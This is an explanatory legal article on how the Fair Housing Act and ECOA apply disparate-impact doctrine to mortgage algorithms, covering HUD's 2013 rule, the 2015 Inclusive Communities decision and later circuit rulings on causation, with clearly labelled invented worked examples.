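# Mortgage algorithms and the Fair Housing Act: HUD's disparate-impact rules, HUD enforcement, and which credit decisions regulators can examine

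## The laws that govern mortgage decisions and the algorithms that make them

The Fair Housing Act is the 1968 U.S. federal law against housing discrimination. It covers renting and selling homes, as well as loans to buy or repair them and loans that use them as collateral. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Justice Department enforce it, and private parties can sue under it.

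Lenders use software at several points in a mortgage decision. Researchers in computer science and law have asked for years whether lending software discriminates, but they have often left out mortgages, the largest loans most households ever take. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) excludes them partly because HUD had "narrow rules making disparate impact litigation difficult". Disparate impact is the legal theory under which a lender can be held liable for the unjustified unequal effects of a neutral practice, whatever the lender intended.

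Whether that was a good reason depends on what the statute allows, what HUD's regulation provides, and which cases HUD chooses to pursue. HUD controls its regulation and its caseload, but only Congress can amend the statute, and courts interpret it.

### Which loans the two statutes cover

The lending section of the Fair Housing Act, in the U.S. Code's *Discrimination in residential real estate-related transactions* (2023), applies to any business that makes or purchases loans that are secured by residential real estate or are for purchasing, constructing, improving, repairing or maintaining a dwelling. The business may not refuse such a loan, or set worse terms, because of race, color, religion, sex, handicap, familial status (broadly, having children in the household) or national origin. The section also covers selling, brokering and appraising homes.

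Congress added the word "purchases" when it rewrote the section in 1988. The older text covered banks and other firms that made real estate loans, and it dealt with denials and terms such as the interest rate. The current text also covers firms that buy loans, which matters because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy mortgages from lenders and set the standards those mortgages must meet.

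The second statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, covers credit in general. Under the U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2020), no creditor may discriminate against an applicant in "any aspect of a credit transaction". The law originally banned discrimination based on sex and marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the rule that implements ECOA, and shares enforcement with the banking regulators and the Federal Trade Commission. ECOA treats a firm that acquires a loan from the original lender as a creditor only if the firm takes part in the decision to extend credit. The Fair Housing Act is broader on this point because it explicitly covers purchasing loans.

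Three loans show how the statutes overlap.

- A couple applies for a mortgage to buy a house. Both statutes apply.
- A homeowner takes a home-equity loan to pay a daughter's tuition. The money has no connection with housing, but the house secures the debt, so both statutes apply again.
- A commuter borrows to buy a car. Only ECOA applies.

An unsecured loan for a new roof would fall under both laws because of its purpose. For the first two borrowers, the choice of statute can still matter in some cases. A claim that a lender turned someone down for being 68 belongs under ECOA, since the Fair Housing Act does not list age, while a claim that the lender objected to three small children belongs under the Fair Housing Act. For race, sex, religion and national origin, a home borrower can use both laws and a car buyer only ECOA. That difference grew in July 2026, when the CFPB's amended Regulation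 B eliminated disparate impact from the ECOA rule, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes.

### Two theories of discrimination

Lawyers bring lending cases under two theories. Neither statute names them; courts and agencies worked them out over decades.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, describe it as basing a credit decision directly on such a characteristic. Kumar and colleagues recount a clear example from congressional hearings held before ECOA was passed, where witnesses testified that some lenders required a single woman to find a male co-signer before they would give her a mortgage.

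Disparate impact does not require such a rule. Suppose a lender rejects every applicant whose oldest credit account is less than three years old. The policy does not mention national origin, and the lender may never have thought about it, but recent immigrants will be rejected more often than people who grew up with American bank accounts. That disparity alone does not make the policy illegal. Gillis and colleagues describe the usual three-step sequence, which lawyers call burden shifting. First, the plaintiff shows that the practice produced the disparity. The lender then offers a business justification, in this case presumably that short credit histories predict default. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose, such as counting twelve months of rent payments in place of old credit accounts. The disputes over HUD's regulations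 have been about who must prove what at each step and how much detail a plaintiff needs at the start.

Disparate impact matters more than disparate treatment for algorithms. A developer can eliminate most of the obvious disparate-treatment claims by deleting the race column from the training data. The model may still use a proxy, an input that stands in for a protected characteristic, as a ZIP code can for race. Proxies are hard to prove because a statistical model may combine dozens of inputs, none of them suspicious alone. Under disparate impact, a plaintiff can instead begin with the model's results. A HUD rule that made disparate-impact claims very hard to bring would therefore have greatly weakened the law's practical effect on mortgage models, so the reason Kumar and colleagues gave at least concerned the relevant doctrine.

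### Where algorithms enter a mortgage decision

A mortgage application passes through several formulas owned by different organizations, and a person usually approves the final decision.

The first is the credit score, a number computed from a person's borrowing record to rank their risk of default. Mortgage lenders long relied on older versions of the FICO score, but this is changing quickly. In September 2026 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, opened a competing score, VantageScore 4.0, to every lender that sells to the two companies (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). Fannie Mae data show that the new score was used in 37% of that month's applications to the company's underwriting software (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*). The two companies will also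 phase in a newer FICO model, 10T, with full rollout planned for September 2028 (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). Because lenders now use different scores, anyone describing the effects of credit scores on mortgage lending has to specify which score they mean.

As of 2022, Kumar and colleagues knew of no successful disparate-impact challenge to a credit score. They thought this was partly because regulators take a generous view of what counts as a business necessity. Lenders can also plausibly argue that scoring expands credit to minority applicants compared with the methods it replaced. The Federal Reserve Board concluded in 2007 that scores had a "differential effect" but no disparate impact, because the credit characteristics behind them did not act as proxies for race under the Board's own definition. That conclusion depends on the definition,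 since under the three-step test above, an input can produce an unlawful disparity without being a proxy for anything.

Next, software called an automated underwriting system recommends whether an application meets a lender's or loan buyer's credit standards. Fannie Mae's is Desktop Underwriter. According to Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025), it draws on the credit report for the age of the borrower's accounts, late payments, credit card use, foreclosures, collections and recent inquiries. It also considers the down payment, cash reserves, debt-to-income ratio, property type, loan length and whether the rate is fixed. The system weighs each factor by the risk it represents and its importance to the recommendation. A large down payment can offset a weakness elsewhere. The possible results in Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* include "Approve/Eligible", "Approve/Ineligible" (the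 credit risk is acceptable but the loan fails another condition of purchase) and "Refer with Caution".

Fannie Mae's list includes no protected characteristics, but several factors could plausibly affect some groups more than others. An old, established credit history helps the borrower, and a manufactured home ranks as the riskiest property type. Fannie Mae has also added inputs that can only help. If a borrower has rented for at least twelve months at $300 or more a month, and has no credit score, a thin credit file or no mortgage on the credit report, the system can count the rent payments in the borrower's favor. It can do something similar with a year of bank transactions. A plaintiff looking for a less discriminatory alternative would study such changes closely, because a large loan buyer is using other evidence of reliability for people whom conventional credit files describe poorly.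 Determining whether these changes narrow racial gaps, and by how much, would require data beyond the list of factors.

Freddie Mac's counterpart, Loan Product Advisor, sorts applications into "Accept" and "Caution". A lender may deliver an Accept loan to Freddie Mac, but a person must underwrite a Caution loan. Freddie Mac says healthy cash flow in an applicant's bank records can change a Caution to an Accept.

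The Federal Housing Administration, which is part of HUD, insures lenders against default on certain mortgages. HUD built its own algorithm, called TOTAL, to assess these loans. HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* describes it as a scorecard that lenders reach through an automated underwriting system, such as Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's. Lenders must run every ordinary application for this insurance through TOTAL, except streamlined refinances and cases where a buyer takes over an existing loan. A rating of "Accept" generally means that the agency will insure the loan without a manual review, while "Refer" sends the file to a human underwriter. HUD forbids lenders to approve or deny a loan based on TOTAL's assessment alone.

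HUD enforces the Fair Housing Act and also runs an underwriting model. *The FHA TOTAL Mortgage Algorithm*, a 2023 article by HUD staff members Hoffberg and Reeder, describes how the department maintains this scorecard for the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). According to the article, HUD uses machine learning and compares the current version with challenger models each year, with more than 100 challengers in the cycle before the article. Hoffberg and Reeder's office also tests the scorecard for compliance with ECOA and looks for specifications that give underserved groups more access to credit. This resembles a search for less discriminatory alternatives and suggests that such a search is feasible on a national scale.

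The evidence they publish is about accuracy, though. They followed nearly 5.8 million approved loans, of which about 450,000, or 7.8%, turned out badly. If TOTAL had ranked borrowers at random, the lowest-scoring tenth would have held about 10% of the bad loans. It held 16% under the first version, 30% under the second and 25% under the third. When they adjusted for unemployment, house prices and interest rates, the third version did better than the second. They give no results by race or sex. They also acknowledge that HUD's records cannot show how rejected applicants would have performed. Fair-lending investigators would want that information to find out how many of the people the model turned away would have repaid.

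After the software makes its recommendation, the lender still decides whether to approve the loan. Many lenders add rules, which the industry calls overlays, such as a higher minimum score than the loan buyer requires. Freddie Mac's *Underwriting Reminders for Loan Product Advisor® Caution Risk Class Mortgages* (2023) tells whoever makes the final decision to follow both the company's guide and their own employer's policies. Two applicants with identical files can therefore get the same recommendation from the same system but different decisions from two lenders. The lender's role also complicates any lawsuit, because a plaintiff has to identify which practice caused the disparity, whether the score, the underwriting system, the overlay or the loan officer's judgment.

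Both statutes also cover pricing, the last stage, so an approved borrower can still have a claim over the interest rate or fees. Lenders and loan buyers use credit scores to set prices, so once lenders could choose between two scores, their choice might have changed the price of a loan. Sinnock (2026), in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*, reported in September 2026 that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had unified their pricing for loans scored with VantageScore 4.0 and classic FICO.

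### How a case starts

A rejected applicant seldom knows much about the laws or algorithms behind the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles her to the specific reasons for the denial, such as a high debt-to-income ratio or too many late payments, but not to information about how the same model treated other applicants. Whether anyone finds that out depends largely on which legal route she takes.

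An applicant can file a complaint with HUD for free. She has a year from the last act of discrimination, according to HUD's *Learn About the FHEO Complaint and Investigation Process* (FHEO is the department's fair housing office). An intake specialist interviews her and checks that HUD has jurisdiction. If her state or city has a fair housing law substantially equivalent to the federal one, and an agency in HUD's assistance program, HUD refers the complaint to that agency, and can take it back if the agency does not begin work within 30 days. Otherwise HUD notifies the lender, which has ten days to answer, and investigates the complaint itself. Investigators can interview witnesses, take depositions and subpoena documents. In a case about an algorithm, the subpoena is the most valuable of these powers, because a lender will not ordinarily give an applicant its model and loan files.

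Throughout the investigation, HUD must try to help the two sides reach a voluntary settlement, a process called conciliation. If they do not settle, the U.S. Code requires HUD to decide within 100 days of the complaint whether there is reasonable cause to believe that discrimination occurred, unless that is impracticable. If HUD finds no cause, its involvement ends, subject to a request for reconsideration. Otherwise, it must issue a charge, a short formal accusation on behalf of the person harmed. The charge may go beyond the grounds in the original complaint, so a complaint about one refusal can lead to a case about the policy behind it.

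Either side then has 20 days under the statute to move the case to federal court, although the Justice Department's public explanation, *Individual Claims Of Discrimination In Housing*, gives 30. If either does, Justice Department lawyers file suit for the complainant, and a jury may hear it. If neither does, an administrative law judge at HUD hears the case. The judge can award compensation, order the lender to change its conduct and impose a civil penalty, which the statute caps at $10,000 for a first violation before inflation adjustments. Only a court can award punitive damages.

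The other main route is a private lawsuit. Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement by private persons*, anyone harmed may sue in federal or state court within two years, whether or not they complained to HUD. The time HUD spends on a complaint does not count toward the two years. A successful plaintiff can recover actual and punitive damages, and often legal fees, and can obtain a court order against the practice. A person cannot sue after agreeing to a HUD settlement over the same events, or after an administrative judge has begun hearing HUD's charge.

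The Attorney General can also sue without an individual complaint, given reasonable cause to believe that a lender is engaged in a "pattern or practice" of violating the Act. A model that applies the same formula to every applicant seems like a natural subject for such a suit.

If HUD stops pursuing disparate-impact cases, complainants can still sue privately, but they lose a free investigator with subpoena power, and HUD no longer sends charges in these cases to the Justice Department. A private plaintiff can also demand the lender's records, but only after filing a complaint that can survive a motion to dismiss. That complaint needs some evidence of a disparity, which she has to find before seeing the lender's files.

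### Who records race

Mortgage applicants have an advantage over other borrowers here. Regulation B's general rule, in the CFPB's *Rules concerning requests for information*, is that a creditor "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. The rule is meant to keep lenders from misusing this information, but it also makes the results hard for lenders or anyone else to check.

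Home loans are the major exception. For a loan to buy or refinance the applicant's main home, the CFPB's *Information for monitoring purposes* requires the lender to request ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. Applicants may decline, but a lender who meets them in person or over video must then record ethnicity, race and sex as best it can from appearance or surname. Separately, Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) in 1975 in response to redlining, the refusal to lend in neighborhoods where people of color lived. The act requires many lenders to report individual mortgage applications along with the applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, and much of this data is public.

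Of the three loans above, the purchase mortgage will normally come with a record of the applicant's race and sex. The home-equity loan usually falls outside Regulation B's monitoring requirement, because the borrower is neither buying nor refinancing a home, but HMDA may cover it if the lender makes enough such loans. The car lender is not allowed to ask about race or sex except in a voluntary self-test of its own compliance, which few lenders run. Kumar and colleagues cite a suggestion that lenders fear the data would confirm complaints of bias, and add that the data might help plaintiffs.

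Analysts of car loans and credit cards therefore have to guess. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which the CFPB has used in enforcement. It combines two census facts, how often people with a given surname belong to each racial group and how each group spreads across neighborhoods:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

In an invented example with two groups, half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. An applicant with that surname lives in a neighborhood that is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75%. The formula assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated within each racial group. It can be tolerably accurate for averages over many borrowers and still be wrong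 about a good number of individuals, and a lender facing a claim will attack those errors.

Mortgage records also have weaknesses. Applicants who apply online can leave the questions about race blank, and the CFPB's instructions for HMDA reports let a company that buys a loan omit the borrower's race. More seriously, a gap in approval rates does not establish discrimination. Courts generally expect a comparison of similarly qualified applicants, so an analyst must account for income, debt and credit history, and people disagree about which of those controls are legitimate. Kumar and colleagues are right that HMDA data alone can neither prove nor disprove discrimination. Even so, a researcher who excludes mortgages for legal reasons loses the part of consumer lending where race is most often recorded and has to study markets where it is mostly estimated.

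## The test HUD wrote in 2013 and the limits the Supreme Court set in 2015

Courts accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act decades before HUD had a regulation on them. By 2013, all eleven federal appeals courts that had ruled on the question allowed such claims, according to HUD's *Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Discriminatory Effects Standard* (2013), the first of its three regulations on disparate impact. A twelfth had assumed they were allowed without deciding the question. HUD also applied the theory in its own cases. In 1993 the HUD Secretary ruled against a mobile home park that allowed no more than three people per home. The limit applied to everyone, but HUD's figures showed that it excluded families with children at more than four times the rate of other households.

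In 1994, HUD, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the banking regulators gave lenders formal notice that disparate impact was one way to prove lending discrimination under the Fair Housing Act and ECOA. Their joint *Policy Statement on Discrimination in Lending*, published in the Federal Register, recognized "business necessity" as the lender's defense. The statement governed the agencies' own enforcement and gave private plaintiffs no new rights. In 1995, HUD applied the same theory to the mortgage purchases of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under a separate statute.

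The courts still disagreed about method. HUD and many appeals courts used burden shifting, while the Seventh Circuit weighed four factors and the Fourth Circuit had one test for government defendants and another for private ones. At the last step of burden shifting, all the courts that used it made the plaintiff prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed, except the Second Circuit, which made the defendant prove that none did. HUD's own administrative judges had placed this burden on the plaintiff in some cases and on the defendant in others.

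### Who has to prove what

HUD's rule took effect in March 2013 as section 100.500 of Title 24 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It settled on this sequence:

1. The plaintiff, or HUD when it brings the case, must prove that a practice "caused or predictably will cause" a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve one or more of its "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests".
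3. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice with a less discriminatory effect could serve the same interests.

The word "predictably" might let a plaintiff challenge a new model before it rejects anyone, because an analyst can run the model on last year's applications and see whom it would have rejected. Some commenters wanted HUD to delete the word because they thought it invited speculation. HUD kept it, pointing out that the statute already protects people from discrimination that is about to occur.

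HUD set no minimum size for the disparity. One commenter suggested requiring a 20 percent difference between groups, and another worried that tiny differences in loan prices would become grounds for a lawsuit. HUD answered that the Act covers too many kinds of practice for a single figure to suit them all.

A practice that passes the second and third steps has a "legally sufficient justification" under the rule and remains lawful despite its effect. HUD defined a "substantial" interest as a core interest of the organization that is directly related to its function, and a "legitimate" one as genuine rather than made up afterward. HUD considered this standard equivalent to "business necessity" in the 1994 statement, and avoided that phrase only because the Act also covers cities and nonprofits.

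The justification also needs evidence and "may not be hypothetical or speculative". HUD declined to say that raising profits or cutting costs would always be a sufficient interest. A mortgage lender should have little trouble showing that avoiding defaults is a core interest, but it needs data to show that a particular model is necessary to avoid them.

Several commenters wanted HUD to require that a less discriminatory alternative be "equally effective", or at least as effective as the existing practice. Some of them relied on *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision on employment discrimination that Congress had since superseded. HUD refused because the alternative already had to serve the defendant's interests, and because neither the 1994 statement nor employment law nor the fair housing cases required equal effectiveness. It added that many housing practices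 are "not readily quantifiable". That reason for flexibility is stronger for a zoning ordinance than for underwriting, where lenders measure default rates to a fraction of a percentage point.

Other commenters wanted defendants to have to adopt any less discriminatory alternative that did not cause them "undue hardship", a standard from disability law. HUD rejected this as too heavy a burden. It also declined to require proof that the defendant had known about the alternative and rejected it before the lawsuit. That requirement would have given lenders a reason not to look for alternatives.

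Two commenters feared that courts would consider an alternative practice's effect on minorities and ignore the lender's credit risk. HUD replied that if credit risk is the reason for the lender's practice, the alternative must also "effectively address the lender's concerns about credit risk". HUD did not say how much additional risk a lender would have to accept.

Lenders commenting on the rule expected lawsuits over automated underwriting and credit scores. One commenter said that lenders had little ability or desire to override a score, because manual underwriting takes time and staff. Another said that even a lender that won in court would face high legal costs and harm to its reputation. HUD did not expect a wave of litigation, since the rule formalized law that courts had applied for years. It knew of no lender that had been held liable for rejecting a minority applicant who failed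 to meet legitimate credit standards. But the 2013 rule applied in full to underwriting models, with no exemption or safe harbor even for lenders that followed the standards of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or other investors.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a lender receives 10,000 mortgage applications, 8,000 from white applicants and 2,000 from Black applicants. The lender uses one model, and a plaintiff proposes another.

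| Invented figures | Current model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 6,400 (80%) | 6,280 (78.5%) |
| Black applicants approved | 1,200 (60%) | 1,320 (66%) |
| Black approval rate divided by white approval rate | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Total loans approved | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| Loans that default | 228 (3.0%) | 236 (3.1%) |

**In step one**, the plaintiff shows that the current model rejects 40% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants. With this many applications, chance would rarely produce a gap of much more than 2 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points needs another explanation.

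The lender will probably answer that the two groups differ in credit history, debt and savings, and that a fair comparison would match applicants on those factors. Those factors are the model's inputs, and a model that uses nothing else gives identical files identical results. Matching applicants on every input therefore eliminates the gap, however much harm the model does. The plaintiff will say that this removes the effect she is challenging. The lender has a better argument if something outside the model explains part of the gap, for instance if one group submitted more incomplete applications.

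At the second step, the lender must prove that it needs the model. It would probably bring a validation study showing that the borrowers the model ranks lowest default most often. The parties could then argue about what "necessary" means, a word HUD said it used in its ordinary sense. If the lender had to show that no other model would work, the third step would be redundant. A court would more likely ask whether the model predicts default and whether the lender relies on those predictions to control its losses. A plaintiff might concede both points and still challenge one input or the minimum score for approval.

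In **step three**, the plaintiff offers the alternative model. It approves 120 more Black applicants and 120 fewer white applicants, keeps total approvals the same, and produces eight more defaults.

Under HUD's wording, the court has to decide whether a model with a 3.1% default rate "could" serve the lender's interest in controlling credit risk. If the law instead required an equally effective alternative, the lender could win by pointing to the 236 defaults. At $50,000 per default (another invented figure), the eight extra defaults cost the lender $400,000, or about $53 for each loan it makes. The lender will say its interest is in the lowest default rate it can get at this volume, which only the current model serves. The plaintiff will say the interest is in keeping defaults at an acceptable level. She will search the lender's files for that level, and if the lender's credit policy allows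 3.5%, she has a strong case. The outcome at step three may therefore depend on how the court describes the interest at step two.

The experts would also dispute the figure of 236. The current model rejected at least 120 of the alternative model's borrowers, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid, and the 3.1% default rate is partly a forecast. The difference between the models is also small. If the two sets of 7,600 loans were separate random samples, chance would typically move the gap between their default rates by about 0.3 percentage points, roughly three times the gap in the table. But the two sets would overlap heavily, so the experts would focus on the loans that only one model approves.

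The plaintiff can do none of this without the lender's data. Some commenters therefore wanted to put the third burden on defendants, noting that lenders and insurers guard their formulas closely. HUD kept it on the plaintiff so that neither side would have to prove a negative. HUD said plaintiffs could demand evidence about alternatives through the pretrial exchange of documents, and judges could issue protective orders to keep proprietary information confidential. This helps only plaintiffs whose cases reach that stage, and reaching it became harder after 2015.

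### What the Supreme Court decided

The case that reached the Supreme Court concerned tax credits for low-income housing. A Dallas nonprofit, the Inclusive Communities Project, sued a Texas agency, alleging that it gave too many credits to developments in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few to those in white suburbs. The trial court found a disparate impact based on the agency's approval rates. From 1999 to 2008, the agency had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units (excluding housing for the elderly) in areas that were less than 10% white, compared with 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white. The court ruled against the agency because it had not proved that there was no less discriminatory alternative. HUD issued its 2013 rule while the case was on appeal, and the Fifth Circuit, relying on the rule, held that the plaintiff had to prove such an alternative existed.

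In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the opinion, joined by Justices Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito dissented. Before the ruling, the conventional wisdom was that at least five justices would limit the Act to intentional discrimination, according to Andrews, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which had urged the Court to do so.

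Kennedy relied on the statute's wording and history. The section on sales and rentals forbids anyone to refuse to sell or rent a home, or "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race. He read the quoted phrase as referring to an action's consequences, whatever its motive. When Congress amended the Act in 1988, all nine appeals courts to consider the question had accepted disparate impact, and Congress left the key language unchanged. It also added three exemptions, including one for reasonable limits on the number of occupants, that would have served no purpose if only intentional discrimination were illegal.

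The lending section forbids businesses "to discriminate" and does not contain the phrase "otherwise make unavailable". Kennedy discussed the words "to discriminate" more briefly. He wrote that the Court had already interpreted similar language in an education law to cover disparate impact, and that one of the 1988 exemptions, for property appraisers, is in the lending section. The holding covers the whole Act.

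Justice Thomas argued that an action is taken "because of" race only if it has a racial motive, and that the Court erred in 1971 when it first recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, an employment case. Kennedy answered that the employment statutes contained the same words and the Court had still allowed disparate-impact claims under them.

The 2015 decision held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, so HUD could not eliminate them in mortgage lending by regulation. Only Congress or a later Supreme Court decision could do that.

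The second half of the opinion sets limits on disparate-impact liability. Kennedy worried that if a statistical gap were enough for liability, businesses would protect themselves by adopting racial quotas, which would raise serious constitutional questions. He therefore called for a "robust causality requirement". A plaintiff who relies on a statistical disparity must identify the policy that caused it, and judges should examine the plaintiff's initial case carefully and resolve cases promptly. Quoting *Griggs*, he added that policies are unlawful only if they are "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". Defendants must also be allowed to explain the valid interest their policies serve.

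The warning about quotas affects how a lender or a court may correct a model. Kennedy wanted remedies to concentrate on eliminating the offending practice and to use race-neutral means where possible. A lender that set a lower passing score for Black applicants would be committing disparate treatment. It is less clear whether a lender may build several models without race as an input, check the results by race and choose the model with the smaller gap. Kennedy wrote that "mere awareness of race" does not doom an effort to address the problems of inner cities, and plaintiffs would argue that this allows lenders to compare models. An opponent could answer that Kennedy was discussing local housing authorities, and that a lender that keeps adjusting its model until the approval rates match has in effect adopted a quota. The alternative model in the worked example would be hard to call a quota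 because it still leaves a gap of 12.5 percentage points.

### How courts have read the causation requirement

After the nonprofit won in the Supreme Court, its case went back to the trial court in Dallas, which dismissed the claim in 2016. The court found that the nonprofit had not shown that any policy of the Texas agency caused the disparity, as the Texas Attorney General announced. The dispute since then has been about when a policy "causes" a disparity between groups whose circumstances already differed.

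The Fourth Circuit read the causation requirement broadly in *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018). A Virginia mobile home park required every adult resident to prove legal immigration status. The plaintiffs showed that undocumented immigrants made up about 36% of Latinos in the state and under 4% of everyone else, so the rule was roughly ten times as likely to exclude a Latino resident as a non-Latino one. Although the park had no part in creating that difference, the court found enough causation for the first step because the park's rule made Latino residents more likely to lose their housing.

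A year later the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by the same Dallas nonprofit against landlords who refused tenants paying with federal rent vouchers. The nonprofit alleged that the policy applied at about 43 apartment complexes in majority-white areas and that more than 80% of voucher households in the Dallas area were Black, as Judge Engelhardt (2019) recounts in *The Inclusive Communities Project, Incorporated v. Lincoln Property Company*. The court held that the Supreme Court's language was stricter than HUD's regulation and applied the stricter version, according to Justia's summary, *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019).

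The Pro Bono Desk Manual's *Discriminatory Effect*, a guide for volunteer lawyers, gives two ways to meet the Fifth Circuit's test. The plaintiff can show that a change in how the defendant enforced a policy caused the disparity, or that the policy caused the minority group to be the dominant group among those it affects. Most voucher holders were Black, but the Dallas landlords had not caused that. Judge Eugene Davis dissented from the 2-to-1 ruling. People For the American Way, a liberal advocacy group that criticized the ruling, quotes him as writing that the majority's requirements were "simply not found in any controlling precedent". The Fifth Circuit (2020) later upheld another dismissal of a suit by the same nonprofit, in an unpublished opinion that dealt mainly with whether *Lincoln Property* controlled the outcome.

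These are rental cases. The lending decisions that HUD collected in 2013 came from trial courts, before the Supreme Court's ruling. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), borrowers challenged a lender that let employees and brokers use their discretion in pricing loans. The judge allowed the case to proceed, finding that the borrowers had identified a specific policy, a disparity and facts suggesting a causal link. In *Ng v. HSBC Mortgage Corp.* (2010), another judge dismissed a claim that offered "little more than buzzwords and conclusory labels".

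After the ruling, the Ninth Circuit considered causation in lending in Los Angeles's lawsuits against several large banks over their mortgages. It ruled for the lenders in 2017 in short unpublished opinions. The city had objected to marketing aimed at low-income borrowers and to pay that rewarded loan officers for larger loans. The court reasoned that such policies would affect borrowers equally regardless of race. That is a strange response to a disparate-impact claim, because the theory concerns policies that apply to everyone. If courts took the reasoning literally, no scoring formula could fail the first step. Unpublished opinions do not bind later panels, so the reasoning carries limited weight.

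The worked example would probably come out differently in the Fourth and Fifth Circuits. Black applicants in it have, on average, weaker credit files before they contact the lender. Under the Fourth Circuit's approach, the plaintiff needs to show that the model turns this difference into twice as many rejections, which she can do. Under the strictest reading of *Lincoln Property*, she might have to show that the lender was responsible for the weaker files, or that the gap opened when it changed its model. Few plaintiffs could show that the lender was responsible. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, objects to the causation requirement for a similar reason: it has produced an analysis "devoid of history" in which, Morris-Sammons argues, courts ignore how earlier segregation still shapes housing.

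Plaintiffs in the Fifth Circuit may have a better chance if they challenge a change of model. Lenders replace and retrain their models fairly often, and approval rates can be compared before and after each change. A plaintiff who found that the approval rate for Black applicants fell from 66% to 60% in the month a new version went live would have something close to the change in enforcement that the court requires.

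### Which part of a model is the practice

The plaintiff also has to say whether she is challenging the whole model, one of its inputs, or the cut-off score below which the lender does not approve loans.

Challenging the whole model is simplest. A lender applies it to every applicant, so it is plainly a policy, unlike the single decision about where to build, which Kennedy thought might not be one. The lender may reply that "the model" is too vague, since it could contain dozens of inputs and the plaintiff has not said which is to blame. HUD said in 2013 that a plaintiff should normally identify the specific practice, but may be able to challenge a decision process as a whole if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. HUD took that idea from the employment statute, and the Supreme Court did not discuss it.

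An input is a more precise target, but its effect can be very hard to isolate. Suppose the lender in the example removes the age of the applicant's oldest credit account and retrains the model, and the Black approval rate rises only from 60% to 60.5%. The total number of accounts and the length of the applicant's mortgage history carry much of the same information, so the retrained model relies on them more. The analyst could repeat the test with every input and find that none matters much on its own, although together they produce a gap of 20 points. A court that required a single input to be identified as the cause would find none. For models like this, HUD's allowance for inseparable processes seems right.

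The cut-off is easier to test, since an analyst can move it and recount the approvals. Lowering it usually admits more applicants from both groups and brings the ratio of their approval rates closer to one, but it also admits riskier loans, which gives the lender a ready justification for keeping it. A lender's overlay may be the best cut-off to challenge. If Fannie Mae's software approves an applicant and the lender's higher minimum score then rules her out, the lender's minimum clearly caused the rejection. The plaintiff can count everyone in the same position by race, and the lender has to explain why it needs a stricter standard than Fannie Mae, which would buy the loan.

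A lender with no overlays might argue that it didn't cause the disparity, because it only followed Fannie Mae's recommendation. Kennedy gave some support to this kind of argument when he wrote that the Texas case should fail if federal law left the agency little discretion. But he was describing a legal constraint, and a lender sells loans to Fannie Mae by choice. HUD had also said in 2013 that a defendant bound by a contract could defend itself by justifying the practice. The plaintiff could also sue the loan buyer, since the Act covers the purchase of mortgages.

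### Whether the 2013 test survived

Lenders and civil rights groups took opposite sides in the Supreme Court case, and each side later found parts of the opinion it could use. The American Bankers Association, the American Financial Services Association and the Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents credit bureaus, filed briefs against disparate-impact liability. The NAACP, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and some real estate trade organizations supported it.

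Lenders argue that the Court replaced part of HUD's test. The 2013 rule requires the plaintiff to prove a discriminatory effect and then requires the defendant to justify the practice. Lenders say that if only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary" barriers are illegal, the plaintiff should have to show from the start that the barrier is one of those. They also note that the Court requires the complaint itself to include facts about causation, which the text of the 2013 rule does not. *Lincoln Property* supports them, at least in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the states in the Fifth Circuit.

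Civil rights groups read the same passages as restating limits that had always existed. HUD (2023) later adopted this view when it restored the 2013 test. Texas had asked the Court to decide whether the Act allowed disparate-impact claims and, if so, what standards and burdens of proof should apply. The Court agreed to hear only the first question. On this reading, it would be odd for the justices to rewrite burdens of proof they had declined to consider.

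The opinion supports the civil rights groups' position on the burdens of proof. Kennedy described HUD's three steps without criticizing any of them. He wrote that defendants may keep a policy "if they can prove it is necessary to achieve a valid interest", which puts the burden of justification on the defendant, as HUD had done. He also wrote that before a court rejects a business justification, the plaintiff must have shown an available alternative that "serves" the defendant's legitimate needs, but he did not say that it must serve them equally well.

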